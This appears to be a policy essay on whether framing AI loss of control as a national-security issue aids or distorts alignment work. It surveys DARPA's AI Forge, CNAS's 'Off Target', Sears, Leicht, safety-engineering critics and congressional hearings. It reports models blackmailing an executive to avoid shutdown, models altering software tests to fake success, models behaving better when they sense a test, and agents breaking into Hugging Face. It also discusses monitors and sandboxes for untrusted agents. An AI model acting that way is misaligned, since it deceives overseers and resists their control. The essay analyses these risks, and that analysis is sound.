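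So the item covers the harm that American models could help people do, and the possibility that foreign models might themselves behave badly. It does not cover the possibility that an American model might deceive its American owner. The plan would deal with such a model mainly under the research item, as a product that wasn't ready for use. The plan does make some preparation for failures that no enemy causes, in a section on incident response that tells agencies to limit the damage to essential services if AI systems fail.

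### How DARPA brought misalignment back

DARPA and NSF launched AI Forge on 1 June 2026, in collaboration with CAISI. They had held a workshop in January with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than fifteen defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop produced a list of fifteen research challenges, five each for interpretability, control and robustness.

The list is much more explicit about misalignment than the Action Plan. DARPA defines AI control as "techniques for building AI systems that reliably execute human intent", which is close to what most researchers call alignment. One challenge covers flawed rewards and goal misgeneralization, the type of failure shown by the agent that ran past the coin. DARPA wants models that recognize when a situation is beyond their abilities and, if the stakes are high, stop to ask a person for guidance.

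Another challenge concerns sandboxes, the sealed environments that limit what an agent can reach. DARPA tells researchers to assume that the agent may not be trustworthy, partly because of "internal misalignment, where the agent's learned goals diverge from operator intent". Because checking every action beforehand would be too slow, the guide suggests requiring approval only for high-stakes actions, and monitoring the rest as they happen or auditing a sample afterwards.

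The third challenge is testing. Capable agents can game an evaluation once they learn they are being tested, so DARPA asks for test environments that keep changing and for deliberate attempts to provoke deception. It also asks for estimates of rare but catastrophic failures, not just average performance. If a system behaves well 99.99 per cent of the time, its average will be excellent even if the remaining failures are catastrophic.

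Most of the robustness research is useful only against adversaries, because it concerns poisoned training data, hostile AI systems and agents that an enemy has taken over. The ten challenges in interpretability and control, two thirds of the list, would be useful even without an adversary, because they address problems that AI systems can cause on their own.

The military reason for each kind of research also sets a limit on it:

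| Kind of alignment research | Why a military user wants it | What that reason leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining a model's behaviour | Operators can find the cause of a failure and predict the next one | Aims that don't affect the mission |
| Teaching a model the intended goal | The system does what its commander meant | Whether the goal is good for anyone else |
| Detecting deception during tests | Test results hold up in the field | Models that no agency plans to buy |
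| Containing an untrustworthy agent | The agent cannot leak secrets or leave its network | Systems so capable that it would be safer not to build them |
| Deciding whose values a model should follow | Little, since the chain of command settles it | Almost the whole question |

A smaller gap within the list itself concerns models that keep learning in the field. DARPA wants such models, and its guide says the operational benefits outweigh the risks. The risks it describes come from an enemy who slips corrupt data into the stream, and researchers are to distinguish that tampering from harmless changes in the data. But a model could also learn a wrong goal from data that no one has tampered with, and this challenge does not cover that case.

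### How much the government has carried out

In *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), the Wilson Center, a Washington research institution, audited progress on the plan's 103 recommendations as of 27 August 2026.

| Status | Recommendations |
|---|---|
| Completed | 7 |
| Partly implemented | 54 |
| In progress | 9 |
| Not publicly verifiable | 33 |

"Completed" here means that an agency has produced a public administrative output, such as guidance or a new programme. The Wilson Center found much less evidence of practical results and observed that the record is strongest where an agency can satisfy a recommendation by publishing something. The audit does not discuss the interpretability item separately, so readers have to judge that item's status from what DARPA and its partners have done.

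They have created a programme, AI Forge. DARPA received nearly 130 responses when it asked universities what they could contribute. In late August 2026, *About AI Forge*, a page from GovSignals, which runs the programme's website, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. GovSignals has since marked the first round of applications as closed.

A university could submit one proposal in that round, on one challenge. Selected teams pitch to a governing council, and the winners get twelve months and at most $1.5 million each, including salaries and overhead. They request computing power and access to frontier models separately. The lead researchers must be US citizens or permanent residents, but the results should normally carry a permissive open-source licence, so alignment researchers elsewhere could use them. Twelve months is long enough to build and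 test a monitoring tool, but it seems short for the foundational questions on DARPA's list.

An October 2026 Department of War press release, which appears in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, lists AI Forge, at $40 million, among the interests the department shares with NSF. If all of that went to projects at the first round's limit, it would fund 26 of them. In the same release, the department dedicates $200 million to Programmable Cloud Labs, part of an effort to modernize research facilities, so AI Forge is a real but not especially large commitment.

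The government also funded interpretability before the Action Plan. EIN Presswire's *New NSF grant targets large language models and generative AI* describes a $9 million grant to Northeastern University for a platform that lets academics examine the internal computations of LLMs. NSF justified the grant as a way to understand a new technology and its effects on society. The military argument has probably brought in more money, but federal interest in interpretability did not begin with it.

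Some of the money for reliable AI goes to work that has little to do with misalignment. Another DARPA programme, CLARA, combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that engineers can check the system's conclusions by logical proof (Daigle, 2026, *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program*). A five-year, $7.5 million Defense Department project takes a similar approach (Ventsias, 2026, *UMD Researcher Helps Lay the Mathematical Foundation*). These projects could produce very dependable systems, but they are less likely to reveal whether a frontier model the department already uses has learned the wrong aims.

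Intelligence agencies face the same temptation to treat every fault alike. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members*, a federal working group is cooperating with IARPA, the intelligence community's research agency, to make LLMs more useful to analysts. The problems it lists include misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and flawed reasoning. Analysts have good reason to worry about all of them, but a model can reason well or badly whether or not it is misaligned.

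The item on evaluating frontier models has produced more results. The Wilson Center cites CAISI's published evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, and a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's cyber capabilities by CAISI and the British AI Security Institute. All three models are Chinese. The auditors could not yet tell from the public record how agencies use the findings.

### Why misalignment is worse than ordinary unreliability

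*Off Target*, a CNAS working paper from March 2026 by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, argues that the Pentagon needs to treat misalignment separately from the errors its engineers already look for when they test equipment. Withers and his colleagues think AI has so far been of limited use to the military mainly because it was not capable enough. They expect trust to become the limit as AI improves.

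They give three reasons for treating misalignment separately. First, better capabilities help an unreliable system but can make a misaligned one worse. A targeting system that has learned to pick the wrong targets will find more of them as it improves. Second, misalignment can go undetected in testing until conditions change. Third, the errors tend to build on one another. A mediocre logistics program wastes some fuel, whereas one that consistently optimizes for the wrong thing can leave a whole supply network vulnerable.

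The evidence comes mostly from tests of commercial models in 2025. In one experiment, researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, gave models access to a fictional firm's email, where they learned that they were about to be shut down and that an executive was having an affair. Leading models regularly blackmailed him to avoid the shutdown. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misaligned behaviour had so far been more severe in experiments than in ordinary use. But it argues that failure in a contrived test still limits how much assurance a developer can offer about more realistic situations.

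A second finding matters more to a buyer because it casts doubt on the tests. In some misalignment evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated over 80 per cent of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10 per cent for its predecessor. When researchers suppressed the parts of the model associated with this awareness, it misbehaved more often. Its good results were therefore partly due to being tested, and an agency that relied on them would have overestimated how well the model would behave in use.

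Models also showed milder faults in realistic conditions. OpenAI tested GPT-5 on conversations that resembled its real traffic, and the model sometimes invented facts or claimed to have done things that its written reasoning contradicted. Sonnet 4.5 occasionally altered software tests to make a failed coding task look successful. A system that falsely reports a task as done is a military problem, even if commanders never encounter one that attempts blackmail.

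CNAS reports that some models of early 2025 were especially prone to cheating for rewards, and that OpenAI and Anthropic then released more capable models that misbehaved less. The evidence therefore does not show that misbehaviour rises steadily with capability. But developers' safeguards sometimes kept pace and sometimes fell behind, so a buyer cannot assume that the next model will be safer than the last.

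Military use may add its own difficulties. Developers usually train models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but a military system may have to withhold secrets, deceive an enemy or support the use of force, and must do so only when authorized. War also produces situations that are not in the training data. CNAS suggests, more speculatively, that the many stories about military AI turning on its operators could influence models in defence settings. It admits that researchers have hardly tested whether a military setting makes misbehaviour more likely.

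The paper's most useful warning is that rejecting products with visible defects, which works well for machine parts, could backfire in the procurement of AI models. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text sometimes reveals an intention to deceive. An ordinary inspector would reject any model whose reasoning contained such an admission, so developers would have an incentive to train their models to stop writing it down. That could hide the fault without removing it and deprive inspectors of their best evidence.

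CNAS therefore recommends that agencies hire alignment specialists and that CAISI study deception and hidden communication. It suggests exercises in which testers act as a misaligned model with access to email or code and try to cause harm undetected. It also suggests buying from at least two independent developers, so that one company's model can check another's and a single fault does not affect every system. These measures would be useful even if no adversary were involved. They have some basis in statute, because the defence authorization act for 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard framework for assessing AI models and the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing them before purchase.

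Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic organization that funds a good deal of AI safety work, supported the CNAS paper. This makes the paper weak evidence of what the military itself wants, though it does not weaken the argument. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is better evidence. In the passage CNAS quotes, the Pentagon accepts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

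### Dependable for its user, dangerous to everyone else

The obvious objection is that a system can serve its military user faithfully and still be dangerous, most simply when the user gives it bad orders. CNAS uses "alignment" narrowly, to mean that a system pursues the goals its operators intend, whether or not those goals are good for society. A system perfectly aligned in this sense could run an illegal surveillance programme without error. That would be misuse, since people chose the goal, and nobody claims that reliability research prevents misuse, but it does show that a dependable system is not necessarily a safe one.

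The objection is more troubling when the danger comes from the system itself. An agent that has learned to seek wider access to computer networks might perform every mission well for two years because good work earns it that access. Ordinary measures of reliability would then rate it above every other system the service has bought.

Defenders of the reliability argument can reasonably reply that such an agent is not dependable, because its record depends on conditions that will eventually change. Anyone who wants to rely on it in a war has to know what its goals are. Finding out requires the same interpretability research, control measures and tests for deception that people worried about loss of control want, so the two groups can fund the same work even if they disagree completely about extinction. DARPA's interest in rare catastrophic failures suggests that at least some officials understand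 reliability in this demanding way.

However, the reply addresses individual systems better than the effect of using many of them. Suppose an agent fails badly once in 10,000 operations, and a service uses it for 10,000 operations a year. The service can expect about one bad failure a year. If research makes the agent ten times more reliable, and commanders then trust it enough to use it for a million operations a year, the service can expect about ten. Total harm falls only if reliability improves faster than use grows. Better reliability could also speed up the gradual dependence on AI that Hendrycks and colleagues described as one way to lose control.

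A military buyer will also stop paying for alignment sooner than the public might want. The Pentagon suffers when a system fails on a mission, but if a model escaped onto the world's networks, most of the victims would be outside the Pentagon. An institution that suffers only part of the harm from an accident tends to spend too little on preventing it. Fear of a rival also encourages it to spend too little, as the Pentagon's strategy shows.

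The reliability argument may not cover the most dangerous model, which could be one that an AI company uses internally to design its successors, long before any army can buy it. CNAS warns that a misaligned model used this way could produce training data that passes its own tendencies on to the next generation. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* lists controlling autonomous research and development among the challenges for the second round of DARPA's AI Forge. The military's concern for reliable equipment has therefore led to research on one of the main routes to loss of control. But AI Forge only lets DARPA pay universities to study how to control such systems, and gives it no power to make companies use the findings.

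## The position that a security frame distorts the problem or makes it worse

People who take this position expect national security institutions to handle AI badly, either by turning to the problems they already know or by creating new ones. Many of these critics take loss of control seriously and want governments to prevent it by other means. Others think that talk of AI escaping human control is speculation and has already done damage by weakening the standards for military equipment.

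### Looking for an enemy

An intelligence agency employs people to study foreign governments, watch foreign networks and catch spies. When its director hears that AI threatens the country, the quickest response is to assign the problem to those people. They will ask who might steal an American model, who might attack with it, and what Chinese models can do. These are good questions, but an analyst could answer all of them without checking whether an American model that nobody has stolen or tampered with has learned the wrong goal.

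The term "AI security" makes this shift easy to miss because people use it for three kinds of work, and an agency could do all three well without anyone working on misalignment. Some mean protecting AI companies from thieves. Others mean protecting an AI system from manipulation, for example by someone who hides instructions in a web page that the system will read. The term can also mean using AI to attack or defend computer networks.

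Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer some evidence of the shift. They labelled passages in their American texts by theme and counted the labels. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress and the president, mentioned China 696 times in its 2019 report. Militarization accounted for 10.67 per cent of the labels in that report, and regulation for 3.34 per cent. In President Biden's 2023 executive order, militarization accounted for 1.60 per cent and regulation for 20.32 per cent. Across all the texts, regulation appeared together with risk 66 times but with adversaries only once.

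These counts show that security bodies talk about adversaries, as one would expect, but they don't show that this talk displaced other topics. The study attributes the difference mainly to each institution's mandate. If that is right, which agency a government puts in charge matters a great deal. President Trump's AI Action Plan is stronger evidence, because it directed CAISI to look for malicious behaviour in foreign models but not in American ones.

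Defenders of the security frame can answer that this is a mistake in how officials apply it. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss loss of control alongside rival states and terrorism, and DARPA has put misaligned agents on its research list, so security institutions can evidently recognize the problem.

Measures against foreigners can also protect against other threats unintentionally. A limit on how much data may leave a data centre slows down a spy copying a model's weights, and would also slow down a model copying itself. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells add that guarding weights against China would also keep them from criminals. Displacement would therefore leave the public with some protection, mostly through containment, but nobody in such a programme would be investigating why a model had copied itself out of the data centre.

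### Nathan Sears and threats to humanity

A government has a reason to build a powerful technology faster if it expects a rival to build it first, but a reason to agree on limits with that rival if it fears the technology itself. Nathan Sears, a Canadian political scientist, built a theory on this difference in his doctoral dissertation at the University of Toronto. *Nathan A Sears (1987-2023)*, a memorial page, reproduces his abstracts.

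Sears wanted to know why states so often fail to act against dangers that could destroy everyone. He applied the idea of macrosecuritization, in which humanity is what needs protecting. Since no world government can declare an emergency, the great powers have to agree that one exists. Sears argued that two accounts of the danger compete for their leaders' attention:

- In **humanity securitization**, everyone is at risk from the technology, and states protect themselves by restraining it together.
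- In **national securitization**, the nation is at risk from another state, and it protects itself by becoming stronger.

When the national account prevails, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger. Sears called the result macrosecuritization failure. He thought three things decide which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence each account's supporters have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat.

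He studied three cases in detail: the attempt to put atomic energy under international control between 1942 and 1946, the negotiations on the Biological Weapons Convention between 1968 and 1972, and AI since 2014. The atomic case fits the theory best. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority for atomic energy. The Americans would not give up their bombs until controls were in place, and the Soviet Union would not stop building its own while the Americans had them. Many of the scientists who wanted international control had by then lost their influence over policy.

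Some of the other threats that Sears examined more briefly had better outcomes. States made at least partial progress on the ozone hole, nuclear proliferation, nuclear winter and biological weapons, so an appeal to common survival is not hopeless.

The theory's account of cause and effect is less certain. Sears counted a case as a failure if states did not do enough to neutralize the danger, so the bad outcome is part of the definition, and the cases have to show that national framing caused it. American and Soviet leaders distrusted each other for many reasons in 1946, and they might have armed themselves whatever words their advisers used. Sears's own first condition, the distribution of power, suggests that rivalry leads to national framing at least as much as the other way around.

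### The case against Aschenbrenner

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee who founded an AI investment firm, gave Sears's readers a clear argument to criticise. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, he called superintelligence a matter of national security and said that the United States must win the race to build it. He expected the government to take over its development in a programme he called "the Project".

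Critics who apply Sears's theory note that Aschenbrenner mentions national security 31 times and humanity six times. Of his seven uses of "existential", three concern a race with China and only one clearly concerns the risk that AI poses to humanity. He worried most that China or another adversary would steal an automated AI researcher just before AI progress rapidly accelerated. These critics think he chose the national security framing that Sears found behind past failures.

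Aschenbrenner argued that racing now would allow more caution later. He thought alignment was solvable, and that a country one or two years ahead of its rivals could spend an extra six months on it at the critical moment without losing its lead, while a country only a month or two ahead could not.

The critics doubt that a government ahead in AI would ever use its lead to slow down. The United States continued the Manhattan Project after Germany's bomb programme had failed, and during the Cold War it feared a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. Officials who had won enormous budgets by arguing that survival depended on AI supremacy would have to tell the same audience that it was now safe to slow down. These precedents support the critics, though a serious accident might change officials' minds.

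The race could also start a war. Aschenbrenner expected superintelligence to be decisive even against nuclear weapons, and a nuclear-armed country that believed him would have good reason to attack before its rival built it. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) makes the same argument and adds that foreign spies may be able to steal the weights despite strict security, which would end the lead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) presents loss of control as a further risk of an arms race, one that policymakers know less well.

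Security arguments have already had some effect on policy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme to develop AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, but it did not become law. Its supporters said the country needed the ban to beat China.

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up safety oversight to stay ahead in AI. He argues that the country would be giving up lasting protection for a brief advantage, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. A gap in test scores is not quite the same as a military lead, but the speed of the change counts against a plan that depends on building a lead of a year or two.

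Abiri agrees that AI threatens national security and argues that the threat calls for stronger regulation. He objects to treating the rival as the main danger, not to the security frame itself, so his complaint is narrower than the one Sears's followers make.

### Whether anything else would work

Some people who share the critics' fears still turn to national security officials because they see nobody else with the influence to act. In 2024 a few advocates reasoned that Republicans who dismissed AI safety as a left-wing cause might listen to generals and intelligence chiefs. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (2024) gives them some support, concluding that none of the many attempts to treat nuclear weapons or climate change as a threat to all humanity has succeeded so far. Buzan and Wæver have suggested that this is partly because humanity, unlike a nation, has no outsiders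 to define itself against.

National self-interest may lead to cooperation. According to Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, states dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The United States gave up its programme so that adversaries would be less likely to obtain such weapons. One of Sears's three main cases therefore began with the national reasoning he warned about. In the nuclear case, too, national security is hard to separate from humanity's security. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, points out that a state that ignores humanity's survival also puts its own at risk.

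The critics answer that governments can do a lot without presenting AI as a threat to survival. Makers of medicines and aircraft routinely report their test results to regulators, and AI companies could do the same. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells mostly agree, but they think a government would probably need to securitize AI before it could register, monitor and control every system above a certain capability. Whether a security frame is worth its risks therefore depends on how much control is needed. If reporting and testing are enough, there is little reason to take those risks, but ordinary politics may be too weak to halt the most dangerous training.

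AI partly resembles Sears's cases. As with the bomb, rival powers are developing it, and some of the scientists who built it are warning about it. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes models that treat AI competition as part arms race and part patent race, in which nobody is sure who is ahead and the winner gains a large reward. That uncertainty could make an AI race worse than the nuclear one, because a government can prove it has a bomb by exploding one, but claims about secret software are hard to check.

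Other differences favour cooperation. In 1946 one side already had the bomb, whereas nobody has superintelligence yet, so an agreement would not require anyone to give it up. More importantly, an uncontrolled AI system might act against the country that built it, which a nuclear bomb cannot do, so even a purely selfish government has a reason for restraint. Sceptics can point out that armies lost little by renouncing biological weapons, which they found hard to use, while a country that stopped developing AI would lose much more, because AI is profitable and useful in peacetime. The Soviet Union also signed the biological weapons ban and secretly kept developing such weapons.

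Together, the cases are a good warning about how rivals behave, but much weaker evidence that a humanity frame would have changed that behaviour.

### Secrecy and concentrated power

In his August 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht expects securitization to go ahead whatever its critics say. He grants that the risks are real. States have long taken control of technologies that threatened their monopoly on force, and he thinks they can do the same with AI because it depends on chips, data centres and heavy investment. He worries that a few officials will end up deciding in secret who may build and use the most powerful systems.

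In Leicht's account, this happens gradually. Officials who have no legal power to delay a model's release ask its developer to wait, and the developer agrees, partly because it fears something worse. Leicht cites OpenAI, which held back its 5.6 models for a while after such a request. Informal requests then turn into formal procedure. Under Executive Order 14409, for instance, the National Security Agency (NSA) helps to define which models are a matter of national security, and the government can see them before release. An agency in that position can delay a release by taking longer over its tests. Each step answers a real danger, so many people will welcome it at the time.

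Secrecy makes it harder to learn from failures. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated what had gone wrong. Leicht thinks many people concerned about safety would have felt much worse if an overconfident intelligence agency had investigated instead. If the findings had been classified, outsiders could not have checked them, and the agency could have claimed that only its own staff knew enough to set policy. He also expects security officials to sacrifice safety when politicians want a system deployed quickly.

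Leicht doesn't think a direct attack on securitization can win, so he proposes ways to spread the power around:

- Civilian agencies such as CAISI should stay involved, because Congress can oversee them more easily than intelligence agencies.
- Congress should pass a limited law soon. He favours the FRONTIER Act, a bill from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte. He fears that a law written in a crisis would give the executive more power, as the PATRIOT Act did.
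- Independent evaluators should test models, so that officials cannot claim a monopoly on expertise.
- The law should protect whistleblowers. An investigator modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which examines transport accidents, could demand evidence about AI incidents without having the power to regulate.

These four proposals depend on one another. An evaluator may be better than the NSA at testing models, but it can't test a model that the government has classified and refuses to share. Only Congress can guarantee access against the wishes of the executive, so legislation is the most important of the four.

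A security official could fairly reply that some of this information should be secret. A public account of how an agent broke into a power company's network would teach others to do it. AI companies also keep secrets, so government testing might increase the number of people who know how a model behaves. Leicht accepts much of this, noting that users can train the safeguards out of an open model and that companies can usually promise only that an attack would be unlikely or slow. The disagreement is over who else should see the evidence.

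His prediction that controls will keep tightening rests on only a few months of events, and he concedes that officials often partly reverse them. Security funding also does not always bring secrecy. DARPA, for example, prefers open licences in AI Forge. Making security policy in the name of humanity would not remove the danger he describes. Responding to Sears's earlier work, Hobson and Corry (2023) asked in *Existential security* whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalize power. An international body with emergency powers to save the species could be at least as hard to hold to account as a national agency.

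### Critics who reject the premise

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute draw on safety engineering, the discipline used to make reactors and aircraft safe. They argue that armed forces already had good methods for deciding whether a system is safe enough to use, and that AI companies and AI safety organizations are replacing those methods with vaguer ones. In their view, these groups justify the change by invoking an arms race and speculative "existential" risks.

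The older methods begin with a risk threshold, the level of risk above which someone has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, helped develop this approach for nuclear power. During a real arms race, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in everyday life. He also thought that in a democracy, experts should measure risks, and the public and its representatives should decide which to accept.

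Engineers can test whether a system meets a safety threshold because the threshold is a number. On the common Safety Integrity Level scale, a level 2 system fails between 0.1 and 1 per cent of the times it is needed, and a level 4 system fails at most 0.01 per cent of the time. If trials are independent, about 300 without a failure give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. The same confidence that it is below 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. When an AI company promises that its model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe", testers have no number to check and no definition of a catastrophe.

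Khlaaf and Myers West call the change "safety revisionism" and argue that it alters the meaning of familiar terms. A safety case, for example, is traditionally a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular place. They object that Google DeepMind treats it as a way of setting targets, when the target should come first. Vice President Vance said in 2025 that the AI future would be won by building things such as reliable power plants, not by hand-wringing about safety. Khlaaf and Myers West reply that power plants are reliable because of safety engineering.

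Their military examples are worrying. The Pentagon's Task Force Lima was supposed to work out how to evaluate general-purpose AI models for defence. It tested broad capabilities and ended with the creation of a unit for rapid experimentation. The Israeli military has used such models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations in Gaza, despite evidence that they perform poorly in Arabic, and their errors can affect which targets are chosen. Another Israeli system used mobile phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, without accounting for children who had no phones.

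These cases show armed forces using poorly tested systems, but not that fear of human extinction was the cause. A military that wants new equipment quickly already has a reason to test it less thoroughly. The arms-race half of the argument has better support, because the Pentagon's strategy puts speed ahead of perfect alignment.

People who fear loss of control generally don't want faster deployment. The Gladstone report proposed banning some models outright. Khlaaf and Myers West cite an article by Hendrycks and Schmidt as an example of arms-race reasoning, although Hendrycks and Schmidt's longer paper proposes deterring a race for superintelligence. The criticism has some basis, because that paper also has a chapter on competitiveness that covers military strength.

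The best reply to Khlaaf and Myers West comes from their own discipline. Three hundred successful trials are evidence only if the system behaves the same way in trials as in use, and some models behave differently when they recognize a test. A military that wants to apply Starr's standards to such models needs research on deception before it can rely on the results. Khlaaf and Myers West's definition of safety is broad enough to cover deception, since it includes hazards that arise from a system's intent. They also wrote before the break-in at Hugging Face, which made harmful behaviour that nobody had ordered look much less speculative, though it was not evidence of extinction risk.

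### Where the critics disagree with one another

Khlaaf and Myers West partly agree with the complaint about displacement. They warn that putting security threats ahead of safety hazards will lead to more failures, because faults in the system itself go unexamined. But they mean faults such as mistranslations and misidentified targets. They would consider attention to escaped superintelligence part of the distraction, whereas the other critics want more of it.

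Sears, Khlaaf and Myers West agree that talk of a race with China makes governments careless. Sears proposed to remedy this by persuading leaders that humanity's survival is at stake. Khlaaf and Myers West object to that kind of claim about AI because they think it lets technologists set the terms of debate by invoking dangers nobody can measure.

Their view of secrecy is close to Leicht's. They say that corporate secrecy and military classification together prevent independent scrutiny, and they want the public to have a say in what risks are acceptable. But Leicht would rely on the kind of outside evaluators whose methods they distrust. One possible compromise is for elected bodies to set the thresholds and for evaluators only to measure whether a model meets them. Leicht's plan doesn't give elected bodies that role, and the other plan has less detail about who could do the measuring.

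### Facts in dispute

Some of these disagreements are about values, such as how much secrecy a democracy should accept. Others depend on what governments do when someone presents loss of control as a security threat:

- Supporters of the security frame expect lawmakers who hear about uncontrolled AI to keep it separate from misuse. Critics expect them to turn the conversation to China.
- Supporters think that people trained to catch spies and saboteurs have methods that also work on a system with no enemy behind it. The displacement argument predicts that those methods will find intruders and miss faults that arose in training.
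- If the frame attracts useful money, budgets approved in the name of security should pay for alignment research. If critics are right, most of the money will go to cyberattacks, weapons and theft.
- A security label might protect this work through a change of government, or it might survive while the work changes.
- After a serious incident, officials could require developers to find out why a model misbehaved and let outsiders check the answer. Leicht's account predicts that they will mainly restrict who may use the model, and keep their reasons secret.

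## What members of Congress heard when witnesses spoke of loss of control

When a witness tells members of Congress that AI systems may act against their makers' wishes, they sometimes discuss that danger but often move on to terrorists or China. Six hearings and meetings between September 2023 and September 2026 show both reactions. Witnesses usually explained misalignment clearly and distinguished it from misuse. Members spent most of the 2023 hearing on criminals and terrorists, and most of a 2025 hearing on China. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, the conduct of American AI systems became the main subject.

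These six sessions are a selection from a much longer list. Committees choose their witnesses, and asking a worried question is not the same as voting for a measure. The sessions can still show whether lawmakers maintain a distinction after a witness draws it.

| Session | What someone said about AI acting on its own | How members responded | Measures proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate homeland security subcommittee, 19 September 2023 | Senator Hassan: AI might "behave in unexpected ways" | Most questions concerned weapons, drugs, forgeries and data | Independent assessment of frontier models; interpretability research |
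| Senate Armed Services subcommittee, 25 March 2025 | Jim Mitre of RAND: AGI might "break out of the box" | Written statement, without questions | A checklist for the National Defense Strategy |
| House Select Committee on China, 25 June 2025 | Mark Beall: "human beings may lose control" of very advanced AI | Most turned to China; one asked about any country, "including our own" | Classified tests for loss of control; more testing by CAISI |
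| House Oversight roundtable, April 2026 | Representative Crane: "engineering our own destruction" | Others raised jobs, fake pornography, energy use and the war with Iran | Action on national security to keep America's lead |
| House cybersecurity subcommittee, 4 June 2026 | Chairman Ogles: models exploit software flaws "on their own" | His opening statement turned to Chinese hackers and biological weapons | Oversight of a voluntary scheme for early government access |
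| Senate hearing "Rogue AI", 30 September 2026 | Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research: models are "scheming" | Some turned to China, others to the developers' responsibility | Liability, outside evaluators, government tests, less computing for AI research |

### Misuse came first

The 2023 hearing covered threats to national security from advanced technology in general. Its chair, Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire, raised both dangers, asking for AI that criminals cannot easily abuse and that cannot easily surprise its owners in harmful ways (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Advanced Technology*, 2023). But she proposed a single remedy for both, computer hardware that would run only "fundamentally safe" systems.

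That remedy suits misuse better than misalignment. A chip that ran only models on an approved list would stop a criminal with an altered copy, but somebody would still have to decide which models belong on the list, which is the hard part with misalignment. Dewey Murdick, who directed Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, also told Hassan that he knew of no clear way to build such hardware.

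Most of the discussion was about people using AI to do harm. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, described armed drones, engineered diseases and forged videos. Hassan asked whether AI could help drug gangs design new versions of fentanyl. She also raised the risk that systems running power or water supplies might behave in unintended ways, and Murdick agreed that safety research deserved federal money. But he expected the next systems to work closely with people, and he suggested licensing their users as states license drivers, which might teach people when to distrust a model but wouldn't change what the model had learned.

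Jeff Alstott of RAND gave misalignment more attention. He said AI systems from leading companies still showed unanticipated behaviour long after release. When Hassan asked what research would make AI safer, Alstott recommended interpretability, which he compared to neuroscience without the surgery. He warned that such methods would eventually fail unless they improved as fast as the AI did.

Alstott also made six recommendations. One was to have independent assessors examine frontier models before and during training and again before release, much as the Federal Aviation Administration reviews rocket launches. Another was to create a protected way for companies and the government to share information about safety problems. Both would be just as useful if there were no threat from terrorists. The other four dealt mainly with stolen models, suspicious customers and companies that make synthetic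 genes.

Mitt Romney, the subcommittee's senior Republican, said the testimony had reinforced his fear, but that he understood only about half of the recommendations. He asked who should be in charge. Alstott replied that existing agencies could handle most uses of AI, but that none had clear responsibility for a system that would predictably kill millions of people.

The Senate had already heard about loss of control when Mitre presented his five problems eighteen months later. His written statement cites testimony that Bengio gave another Senate subcommittee in July 2023. Mitre's opening example, however, was about power that people would control. He asked what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers, which might upset the balance between attack and defence in cyberspace.

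Human attackers were also prominent when the House cybersecurity subcommittee met in June 2026. Its Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, began by saying that the hearing would cover agents as well as Chinese models, according to the transcript in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026). He said that models could now find and exploit unknown software flaws without help. In the text that the subcommittee released, he then asked his colleagues to imagine a Chinese state hacker with such a model. His next example was a foreign adversary that copies an American model and removes the safeguards against helping to build biological weapons.

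Ogles called these models an advantage in the right hands and a weapon in the wrong ones. This is a sensible way to think about hackers, but it doesn't cover an agent that attacks someone without being asked to, as OpenAI's agents did about five weeks later.

### How a blackmail test became a question about China

Loss of control came up repeatedly at the June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, even though the committee exists to study the rivalry with China. The transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

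Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told the committee that people can misuse AI systems and that the systems can also do things "not intended by their creators". As an example of the second danger, he cited the blackmail test that Anthropic had run on Claude Opus 4, then its most advanced model. He added, "We can manage this at home, but we can't manage this in China."

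Representative Neal Dunn had read about the test in Clark's newsletter. He was disturbed by the idea that his computer might turn on him and use his banking data, and asked whether he should worry. Clark said no, because American companies do this kind of research and publish it, increasingly in partnership with CAISI. He suggested that the country keep doing this and study Chinese models closely for the same behaviour. He said Americans would learn about a fault in an American model but not about one in a Chinese model, and that severe risks could come from Chinese models.

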